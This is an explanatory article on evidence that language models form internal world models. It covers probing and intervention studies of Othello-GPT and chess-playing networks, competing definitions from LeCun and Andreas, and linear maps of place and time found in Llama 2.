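# Evidence on whether language models build internal world models

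## What people mean by a world model in a language model

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that a system can use to answer questions about it, predict what will happen in it or choose what to do. The term has a fairly clear meaning in robotics, where engineers build such models on purpose. Its meaning is much less clear for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train these programs to predict text and don't build a world model into them, so a world model inside one would have to be a by-product of training.

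Researchers disagree about whether language models learn a world model as a by-product of training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network which predicts text accurately learns a compressed and usable representation of the world behind the text. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, contrasts his view with that of Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, who attribute the success of language models to approximate retrieval from a very large store of memorised text. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

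Some of this disagreement is about what "world model" means. The phrase covers at least four claims, some much easier to establish than others. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report "heated conversations where it's not clear what people are actually arguing about".

### Language models, probes and interventions

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the start of a text, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a passage, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Most models in use have been trained further to follow instructions, to write out intermediate reasoning before an answer (a *chain of thought*) or to use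 tools such as a web browser. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs act on an environment and the results come back as input.

A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between its input and its output. Andreas (2024) explains in *Language Models as World Models* that the model attaches a long list of numbers to every word and revises these lists at each layer, then uses the last word's list to make its prediction. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, so researchers use a *probe* to find out whether they encode a particular fact, such as whether the door in a story is locked. They collect texts for which they know the answer, record the model's activations without changing the model, and train a small function, often a single matrix, to output the answer from them. The function has to be small because, as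 Andreas points out, if the probe were a deep network, its success might only mean that the probe itself had learned to interpret the story.

An *intervention* is an edit to the model's activations. The researcher overwrites the activations that represent a locked door in a story with ones that represent an open door, lets the model continue the story, and checks whether the characters now walk through.

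Andreas argues that stories follow from states of the world: an event changes the state, and a sentence describes the change. A good way to predict the next sentence reliably is therefore to infer the current state, work out how it will change and describe the outcome. This is a reason to look for representations of such states in a language model, but it doesn't establish that training produces them, since a model might achieve most of the same accuracy using surface patterns.

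### Four claims under one name

Writers use "world model" for any of the following.

- *Decodable state*: a probe can read a fact about the state of the world from the network's activations.
- *Used state*: the decodable state also causes the network's output, so that an intervention on the state changes the output as the edit predicts. A state that a probe can read but that plays no causal part in the task is an *inert representation*.
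- *Coherent model*: what the network has learned is consistent over the whole domain, including situations that were rare or absent in its training.
- *Action-conditioned model*: given a state and a possible action, the system predicts the next state, and it can use the prediction to choose actions. *Planning* is choosing in this way, by comparing the predicted results of alternatives before acting.

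A game of tic-tac-toe can be written as a list of the squares the players took, in order, with X first. If play stops as soon as someone completes a line, there are 549,946 such lists, counting unfinished games and the empty list. A programmer could store each list next to the board it leads to. The resulting table would give the right board after every move of every possible game, but it would contain no model of tic-tac-toe, because no row depends on any other. Li and colleagues use this kind of lookup table to argue that perfect accuracy does not establish a world model, and that one has to look at how a system works.

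Suppose a small language model has learned tic-tac-toe from written game records. Its input is the moves so far and its output is the next move, so the board appears in neither. Suppose also that nine of its activations track the board, one per square, with 1 for an X, −1 for an O and 0 for an empty square, but the later layers don't use them. Those layers instead pick a move from stored statistics about which moves tend to follow the last two or three. A probe will easily find the board state in the activations, but that state has no effect on the output. If a researcher sets all nine numbers to zero, the model will output the same move as before.

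Now suppose the later layers do depend on the nine numbers and give probability only to squares marked empty. If the researcher changes the entry for square 5 from 0 to 1, the model stops predicting moves to square 5, although nobody has played there. This is a used state, but it may still not be a coherent model. For example, suppose none of the training games opened in the bottom right corner, square 9. The move lists 1-5-9 and 9-5-1 lead to the same board, with X in two opposite corners and O in the centre, but on the unfamiliar list 9-5-1 the early layers wrongly leave square 1 marked empty. The model then predicts legal moves after 1-5-9, but after 9-5-1 it gives probability to square 1, which X already holds.

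Even if that is repaired too, so that the nine numbers are right after every legal list, the model can still choose its moves by habit, playing the move that players in the records most often made from the same position. The position above is a trap. It is O's turn, and if O takes a corner, say 3, X has to block the diagonal at 7. That block gives X two open lines (1-4-7 and 7-8-9), and O can stop only one. A system with an action-conditioned model can discover this before it moves. It computes the board after O plays 3, then the board after X plays 7, finds the double threat, tries the other squares in the same way and chooses an edge. A system that plays by habit will also choose an edge if the people in its records were good at tic-tac-toe. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell which system was playing.

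The four claims are convenient to list in order, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A program could plan quite well with a model that is right only for common openings, so it could have an action-conditioned model without a coherent one. The difference between tracking and predicting is also smaller than it looks, because a network that keeps the board up to date already applies each move it reads to the current board. The action-conditioned claim adds that the system can apply the same rule to a move that nobody has made, and that the result can affect its choice.

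### The criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Li and colleagues turn the claims about decodable and used states into definitions that an experimenter can check. They start from a world $W$, which can be anything from a living room to the set of pairs of whole numbers. Observation of the world produces data $X$ by way of a function $\alpha$ (for photographs, $\alpha$ includes the camera). The network turns $X$ into an output $Y$. Cut the network at some layer, and it becomes an early part $f_1$ and a late part $f_2$ with the activations $Z$ between them:

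$$W \xrightarrow{\alpha} X \xrightarrow{f_1} Z \xrightarrow{f_2} Y$$

The activations contain a world model $M$ if there is a function $\varphi_1$ from $W$ to $M$ and a function $g$ from $Z$ to $M$ such that

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

There are two ways to get from the world to $M$, and both must give the same result. The first, $\varphi_1$, describes the world directly in simplified terms. The second lets the network observe the world, then uses the probe $g$ to read the simplified description off its activations. For tic-tac-toe, $M$ is the nine-entry board.

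Both functions must be simple. For example, $g$ could be linear. Without this restriction the definition would be empty, because one could choose any $g$ and call the result $M$. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi_1$, because nobody has a mathematical description of most worlds. For $\varphi_1$, Li and colleagues settle for functions that a person can understand, and they concede that this is vague.

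Their worked example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues built in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its activations was an excellent measure of whether the reviewer was pleased. In this example, $W$ includes the reviewers and their feelings, $X$ is the text, $M$ is the reviewer's sentiment, and $g$ selects that activation.

The added conditions rule out states that satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers $M$ from the raw input $X$. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear representation of gender and geography, for example, so a probe that finds the same representation in a network's activations may have found something that was already in the data. Li and colleagues give another example, from dynamical systems theory. If someone records a single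 quantity over time from a system with $n$ variables, a theorem by Floris Takens shows that, under mild conditions, windows of $2n+1$ successive readings already contain a smoothly deformed copy of the whole system. A network that seems to have reconstructed the system from that one quantity may therefore have added nothing to its input.

The tic-tac-toe network described above fails this condition too. Its input can be encoded as 81 numbers, one for each pairing of a turn with a square, with a 1 wherever that turn took that square and 0 elsewhere. The board entry for a square is then the sum of its numbers over X's turns minus the sum over O's turns. Because this is a linear function of the input, recovering the board from the activations with a linear probe gives almost no evidence of what the network has computed. In a game such as Othello, where a move can flip pieces already played,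 the board is not a linear function of this input. When the input and the activations differ too much in size for a fair comparison, Li and colleagues suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function as a control and checking whether a probe does as well on its output.

A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function recovers $M$ from the output $Y$. When the task is to print the board, a board inside the network is no surprise. (Others use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different matter.)

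The *causal* condition concerns $f_2$, the late part of the network. Li and colleagues imagine activations that divide into two blocks, where one contains a world model and $f_2$ depends only on the other. The tic-tac-toe model was an example, since its board had no effect on the output. They think this could also happen in practice, because with enough activations some linear function will probably pick out an aspect of the world that the network never uses. The strongest version of the condition is causal completeness, where $M$ alone determines the output, so that $f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$ for some function $\varphi_2$. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete model inside ChatGPT. The weaker version requires only that $M$ determine some aspect of the output, and that this aspect vary. Radford's group had tested this on their review network. When they held the sentiment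 activation at zero, the network generated negative text, and when they held it at one, it generated positive text, although the activation did not determine the next character.

These criteria are lenient about coherence. Li and colleagues call a world model *local* when the equations hold for only some of the world's states, and they speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also accept approximate equality, so a network can meet the definition and still produce much of its output from brittle rules of thumb. The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions. A network qualifies if it represents the current state, and Li and colleagues leave a joint model of states, actions and results to future work.

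### Predicting the result of an action

For Yann LeCun, what they leave out is the definition. LeCun, a New York University computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models as an alternative to language models. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he described a world model to his audience in April 2026 as a system that takes the current state of the world and an action one imagines taking, and predicts the state that will result. He had already used this definition, which he took over from control engineering, in an earlier position paper. There LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, wrote it as

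$$s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$$

where $s$ is a representation of the state, $a$ an action and $t$ the time step.

An agent with such a predictor can plan. It estimates the present state from its senses, proposes a sequence of actions, and applies Pred repeatedly to predict the states that would follow. It adds up a cost over those states and revises the sequence until the cost is low. It then carries out only the first action or the first few, observes what happened, and starts again. LeCun does not claim to have invented this method. Engineers have used forward models since the 1950s, under the name of model-predictive control. In his proposal, unlike theirs, the system learns its predictor and much of its cost function from data. Gu (2026), in lecture slides for a Stanford course, quotes Jitendra Malik's complaint that control theorists already had a good term, "dynamics model",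 and that the term "world model" has left everybody unsure which definition is under discussion.

LeCun wants the predictor to model only the aspects of the world relevant to the task. A driver, for example, needs to predict whether the next car will stop but can ignore the leaves on the trees. LeCun's 2022 paper calls the world model a kind of simulator of the relevant aspects, while the slides for the Brown lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), list "world simulators" among the things a world model should not be.

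LeCun contrasts planning with a reactive mode, in which a policy goes straight from state to action, $a[0] = A(s[0])$, without predicting outcomes. His slides class agents built on language models as reactive, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". In the lecture itself he was slightly more careful, saying that almost none of them can predict outcomes. Both are empirical claims that do not follow from how language models work. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that text is full of passages that describe an action and then its consequences, so next-token training can also train the kind of prediction LeCun asks for. But good choices alone do not show that an agent is predicting outcomes, because LeCun's own paper describes how an agent can plan its way through a task and then train its reactive policy to reproduce the actions that the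 planning found.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a scale that covers both definitions. He compares three models of the solar system. A map shows the planets' sizes or distances, and a reader can use it to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther from the sun Saturn is than Mercury. It cannot be used to predict where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can be used to predict that and the date of the next eclipse. But its gears fix the orbits, so it cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. A simulation that computes the gravitational forces can, but it takes far more computation to run and far more work to set up. Mitchell, summarising a blog post in which Andreas makes the same comparison, adds a level below the map, a lookup table that stores answers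 to a fixed list of questions.

For Andreas, then, being a model is a matter of degree. It depends on which questions something can be used to answer and how much work someone must do outside it to get the answers. Li and colleagues present their definition as a way to make his "map" precise. The orrery, which lies between the map and the simulator, corresponds to what Zhu calls passive prediction, where a system learns how things usually unfold but not how they respond to an action. LeCun's definition is closer to the simulator because it requires predicting the effects of actions, though not in as much detail.

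In August 2024 Andreas judged that the language models of the time fell somewhere between maps and orreries when producing ordinary text, and could answer harder questions only when they had tools or room to reason in writing. He gives the example of editing a model so that it names Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the chief executive of Apple. What the model represents about Google does not change to match, and he likens the edit to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it somewhere else. The edited fact affects the output, so it is part of a state the model uses, but that state is no longer coherent.

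Mitchell questions the comparison because somebody has to read a map or turn an orrery's crank, and it is not obvious what plays that part inside a network or a brain. An intervention can partly answer this by showing that later layers depend on a state that earlier layers computed, but it leaves open whether anything in the network uses that state to work out what would happen next.

The difference between these claims matters because LeCun has also argued that systems that cannot plan pose no existential threat, and that argument depends only on action-conditioned models. But people often cite evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For instance, they treat a board or map that a probe recovered from a network's activations as proof that the network can predict the results of its actions.

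## Board states inside networks trained on game moves

The best-known example comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Games suit this research because researchers know the true state exactly. A chess network's input contains only the moves, for example, but researchers can replay them to get the full position, including facts that a glance at the board does not reveal, such as whether a player may still castle. Nobody has a complete record of the situation behind a news article, so researchers who probe a network for that situation have little to check the result against.

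In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess moves, written in a notation that let them test with simple prompts whether a model's predictions fitted the position. The predictions suggested that the models tracked the board, but the group did not look for a representation of the board in the activations. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a more recent benchmark, adds that many other tests of world models mix state tracking with perception, planning or language understanding, which makes it hard to tell why a network failed. It also warns that, in games, a large network can memorise much of a small, regular problem or get through it using shortcuts.

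### How Othello-GPT learned legal moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations* because its rules are simpler than those of chess but it has far too many possible games to memorise. Three of them, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, later wrote the criteria for world models described above.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. The colour of a square can therefore depend on moves made all over the board and on their order. In the notation of Li and colleagues, where letters name rows and numbers name columns, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on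 D5 is trapped between C5 and E5 and turns black. If White replies at C6, D5 is trapped on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns white again. D5 has then changed colour twice, but the move list contains only C5 and C6. The network has no token for D5, because the square starts occupied and can never be played.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It starts with random weights, and nothing in its input indicates that C4 lies below B4 or that there is a board. It is trained to predict the next move from the moves so far. Li and colleagues trained one version on about four fifths of a collection of 140,000 human games, mostly from championships, and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

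Li and colleagues then checked whether the network's top prediction was a legal move in games it had not been trained on. The prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened at C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was 0.02%. This shows that the network was not reproducing memorised move lists, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar positions because, as they note, different lists of moves can lead to the same board.

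### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the network by running it on many partial games and recording its activations after each layer. They replayed the same games by the rules to get the true positions, then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the activations. They tested the probes on positions not used to train them.

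Linear probes misread 20.4% of squares even at the best layer, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network's result is better than the 47% error of always guessing "empty" because even a random mixture of the moves preserves some information about them. A two-layer probe misread only 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the network trained on random games, and 9.4% for the championship version. Its error rate on the untrained network was about 25%, so it could not accurately reconstruct the board from a random mixture of the moves.

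A probe cannot show whether the network uses this board to predict moves, so the group edited the board in the network's activations. For example, after Black opens at C5, White can legally play C4, C6 or E6. An experimenter changes the activations until the probe's output for D5 is white, without changing the list of moves given to the network. On the edited board, White's legal moves are B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, and C6 is illegal. If the network computes its predictions from the board in its activations, it should now predict these five moves.

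To make the edit, they hold the probe fixed and adjust the activations $x$ in small steps,

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probe, $B'$ the desired board, $\mathcal{L}$ the mismatch between them and $\alpha$ the step size. Training a probe changes the probe to fit the activations, and this does the reverse. One layer is not enough, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves and tend to restore the original disc. Li and colleagues got the best results when they repeated the edit over five successive layers.

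They scored the edit by taking the network's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counting the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. If the edit to D5 had no effect, the network would still rank C6 among its top five and would score at least two errors. Across 1,000 test positions, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Across another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. So Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Because the method changes one square at a time, it can also show which squares a prediction depends on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had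 learned something about which legal moves good players choose.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The two-layer probe left some doubt about whether the network or the probe had computed the board, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The result for the random network partly resolves this doubt, but the trained network might still have done only part of the computation, with the probe doing the rest.

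In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The probe at the best layer was 99.6% accurate, slightly better than the two-layer probe had been with black and white.

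A linear probe fails on colours because it would have to multiply two variables. Let $m$ be 1 for a square that is mine, −1 for yours and 0 for empty, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the square, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is $m \times t$. A linear function can add $m$ and $t$ but cannot multiply them, so the probe will fail even if the network represents both perfectly. Li and colleagues had concluded from the failure that the representation was essentially nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk projecting their own categories onto a network. People watching a game naturally think in terms of black and white, but the network only needs to represent whether each piece belongs to the player to move, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players.

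A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a state, because the network may represent the state in different terms from those the probe was trained to predict. The successful linear probe is much better evidence that the network represents the state than the nonlinear one, because it does little computation of its own.

The linear code also makes editing simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added one fixed list of numbers, taken from the probe, to the activations at each layer. Errors averaged 0.10 with this edit, 0.12 with the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. When they erased discs, the figures were 0.02, 0.11 and 2.73. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, a linear code also lets researchers trace what each part of the network contributed. For example, the first-layer components that copy information from earlier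 moves already record which squares players have taken. Some attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's.

Part of the probe's accuracy is easy to achieve. A square is occupied once someone has played there, so empty squares are a linear function of the input, as the whole board was in tic-tac-toe. The difficult part of Othello is the flipping. To isolate it, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a baseline of how much of the board one could predict if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty closes 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect reading, so the board in Othello-GPT counts as learned under the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The result does not depend on a deep network, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes also work on a single-layer Othello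 network.

### Chess games played by people

All the clean results so far come from random games. Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their methods on the network trained on human Othello games, which raised the possibility that networks develop a clean representation of the board only when the data are artificial and very plentiful. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small. He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, roughly 120 times as many games as in the larger of the two human Othello collections. The networks were trained to predict the next character of games written in ordinary chess notation.

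Standard chess notation usually records where a piece lands but not where it came from, so to continue a game after "Nf3", a network has to work out which knight moved. Karvonen's larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and all 100 games in a sample of its play had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn. Linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Following Nanda and colleagues, he trained separate probes for White's turns and Black's. They classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes on a network with random weights.

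In each of 5,000 positions, he found the piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations. After this edit, 92% of the moves he sampled were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were legal on that board, mostly because the network still moved the missing piece.

This test is less demanding than the one for Othello, since a network could pass much of it by not moving that one piece. But only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square. Those moves are hard to explain unless the network uses the edited board. The edit was also imprecise, since deleting a pawn weakened the probe's readings of the other pawns. When Karvonen tuned the strength of the edit separately for each move, the legal rate rose to about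 98%, so some of the remaining errors come from the editing method.

Unlike random games, human games reflect the players' skill, which isn't stated in the text but helps predict the next move. Karvonen found that a linear probe could tell games by weak players (rated below 1550) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% on a random network. He then had the network play a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from positions reached by 20 random moves. It won 16.7% of these games normally and 43.2% when he added a "high skill" direction to its activations. He thinks that after 20 random moves the network predicts the continuation of a game between poor players, and his probe did classify 99.4% of such games as low-skill. So the network's moves depend on an estimate of the players' skill as well as on the position.

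### The "bag of heuristics" objection

Probes and edits show that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but not how it computes it. In the summer of 2024, researchers in a training programme run by Neel Nanda published an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT has learned many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than a compact procedure for updating it.

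One rule in the first two layers is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but it misfires when the disc on B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and the network then reaches the right colours only in later layers. Across many games, the probe's reading of a square often moved up and down from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were summing the outputs of many fallible rules.

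They also looked at how the network works out legal moves from the board. A move at a given square is legal if, in some direction, there is a run of opposing discs with one of the mover's own at the end. There are 1,036 such patterns. In layers 4 to 6, they found individual neurons (single activations inside a layer) that responded almost perfectly to small groups of patterns that made the same move legal. These neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% under a looser standard. Turning off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected other moves.

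The report leaves open whether the network also contains a compact algorithm that the group did not find, and some people who replied to it questioned whether such an algorithm would really differ from a large set of local rules. One commenter pointed out that a normal program for checking legal moves, once compiled, also runs as a long series of local checks. A network performs those checks in parallel, so they may look like unrelated rules even though a short description generates them all. Such a description exists here, because there is one rule for each of the 1,036 ways to choose a square, a direction and a number of discs in between so that the line fits on the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, likewise describes the rules for flipped discs by a single template, with a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at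 which the line ends.

Another reply was that the architecture limits how the model can compute the board. A person updates the board one move at a time, in up to 60 consecutive steps. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and it cannot compute the current board from its finished boards for earlier moves, because those are ready too late to use. It has to combine partial results instead, and fallible local rules may be close to the best that a network with this architecture can do.

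The edits work however the network arrives at the board, so they remain evidence that the network uses a board state even if it computes that state with heuristics. The heuristics reading does cast doubt on the third claim, that the model is coherent. The network learned each rule separately from examples, so a rule for the top left corner need not agree with the corresponding rule for the bottom right. The success of the edits on unreachable boards is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, because an impossible board can still consist of familiar lines, and rules that check one line at a time would handle it. *How High Is 0.6?* counts only 34 illegal top predictions in 58,992 positions, though a program of a few dozen lines would make none. Other researchers test coherence more directly by retraining Othello networks on new tasks about the same board.

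Nanda and colleagues had already found that the network does not rely only on its representation of the board to predict moves. From about move 30, it often had the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares became correct. Most empty squares are legal moves near the end of a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions as intended in this phase, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without an edit. The representation therefore influences late-game predictions but does not fully determine them, so Othello-GPT lacks what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call causal completeness.

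### Other architectures and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later tested whether the result was peculiar to one network by training seven models on Othello games, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board, and report that the models' board features closely resemble one another. This similarity suggests that such networks naturally learn the board, but two networks could also learn the same mistake.

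In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) varied the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Another variant deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and also changes the starting position and the test for legal moves. They trained eight-layer networks, each on one game or on an equal mixture of two. All the networks predicted legal moves almost as well as possible.

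Chawla and colleagues found that a network trained on two games stores the board in largely the same way for both. They trained a linear probe on one game and used it to edit the network's representation of the board in the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with a probe trained on that game, even for the game that deletes discs, where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

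Chawla and colleagues also trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled move names, so that the same token stood for different squares in the two games. The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. A single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. They then fed the network moves from the ordinary game, rotated its activations at one layer, and got near-perfect predictions for the scrambled game. This is strong evidence that the network's representation of the board is more than a rearranged copy of the input tokens.

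When a network is trained on a mix of two games, the same early moves may be legal in both but lead to different boards. The best prediction is then an average over the two sets of legal moves, weighted by how likely each game is. The network uses a shared representation where the games agree and separate ones where they conflict. Chawla and colleagues found a component in the middle layers that encodes which game is under way, and they could switch the rules the network applied by editing it.

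### From legal moves to search, and from games to ordinary text

None of these experiments shows that a network searches over moves. Othello-GPT was trained on random games, in which every legal move is equally likely. The best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability, so it depends on the current board and looking ahead cannot improve it. Nanda and colleagues found that the activations encode which discs each move flips, and that editing this code changed the predictions. The network therefore represents the effects of moves already made, but LeCun's definition requires predictions about moves that have not been made. Such predictions would be more useful in Karvonen's network, because it was trained on games played by people who were trying to win. The larger version took 64% of the points against Stockfish's weakest setting, which he rates at about 1300. But he did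 not test whether it looks ahead, and a network could reach this level by choosing moves that people often play in similar positions.

The step from these networks to general language models is also large, and the opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) makes it quickly. It cites Othello-GPT and the chess network as key evidence that language models trained only on tokens "demonstrably build internal world-model representations", and uses this to answer LeCun's claim that they cannot plan. Othello-GPT does refute the general argument that a network trained to predict tokens can learn nothing beyond surface statistics, because one counterexample is enough to do so.

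The Othello-GPT result does not establish that a model trained on ordinary text has similar internal states. All 20 million of Othello-GPT's training games use one small board with fixed rules, and a wrong colour on a single square can make a prediction illegal, so training constantly penalises errors in the state. A model trained on the internet meets a new situation in almost every document and can often predict the next word well without tracking that situation. Dubois's reply to LeCun also conflates representing a state with being able to plan.

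Experiments on general models suggest that how easily a probe can decode a structure differs from how much the model uses it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models such as Qwen3 a list of fruit names produced by a random walk on a grid, with one fruit at each point, and asked for the fruit two steps from a given one. A linear probe could recover which fruits were neighbours about equally well whether or not the prompt also contained worked examples from other grids. But the models answered much better with the examples, and erasing the grid from their activations harmed their answers more when the examples were present.

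## Representations of place and time in general language models

Places and dates, like board games, are useful for research on general language models because the correct answers are known, such as the latitude of Los Angeles or the year Dante died. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used such facts to look for a literal map of the world inside Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. The paper provides the best-known evidence that a model trained on ordinary text contains a decodable state of the world.

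### A map and a timeline in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six lists of entries with known locations or dates. Three contain places in the whole world, the United States and New York City. The other three contain historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They gave the model each entry separately and recorded the activations at the entry's last token after every layer.

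For each layer they fitted a linear probe by ridge regression,

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

where each row of $A$ holds the activations for one name and the matching row of $Y$ holds its latitude and longitude, or its date. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the probe's weights small, which limits how far it can fit accidents in the data. They scored the probe on names left out of the fitting. Their main score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every name the average position.

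The table shows $R^2$ for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. The error columns are for the largest model. For a given name, the error is the share of names whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| List | Names | $R^2$, 7B | $R^2$, 70B | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
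|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Accuracy rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Pythia, an open family of smaller models, did clearly worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because it was trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely helped. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt also made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably.

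Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that these scores could be misleading. Suppose the model encodes only which country a place is in, as a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, with nothing to indicate that France is next to Spain. A linear probe could still give each country's feature weights equal to the latitude and longitude of that country's centre, and so predict that every place is at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned the geography from the researchers' labels, even though the model contained no map.

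To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe with one country left out and tested it on places in that country (for the other lists they left out a state, a borough, a century, a decade or a year). Errors rose, especially for places, but for most lists they stayed far below chance. Predictions for a missing country tended to be in the right position relative to other places but wrong in absolute terms. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They concede that the model might instead have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that doesn't follow national borders, such as features for larger regions.

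### What the neuron edits showed

To test whether the model uses the map, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons with weights pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found several whose activation tracked position or date across all the types of name in a list. This is better evidence than an accurate probe that the model itself represents the information, because nobody had fitted the neurons to coordinates.

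They then edited one of these neurons, in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, whose activation has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. For one song, one film and one book, they gave the model the title and creator followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would indicate the decade, and fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values. In all three cases, this could change the model's prediction.

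They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and searched Wikipedia articles for the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, these passages were about climate, and the model got worse at predicting codes such as "Aw" for a tropical savanna. For another, the word to predict in many of the passages was "Europe", as in a sentence about one of the continent's oldest cities. For one of the time neurons, most of the passages were about singles and albums of the early 1990s.

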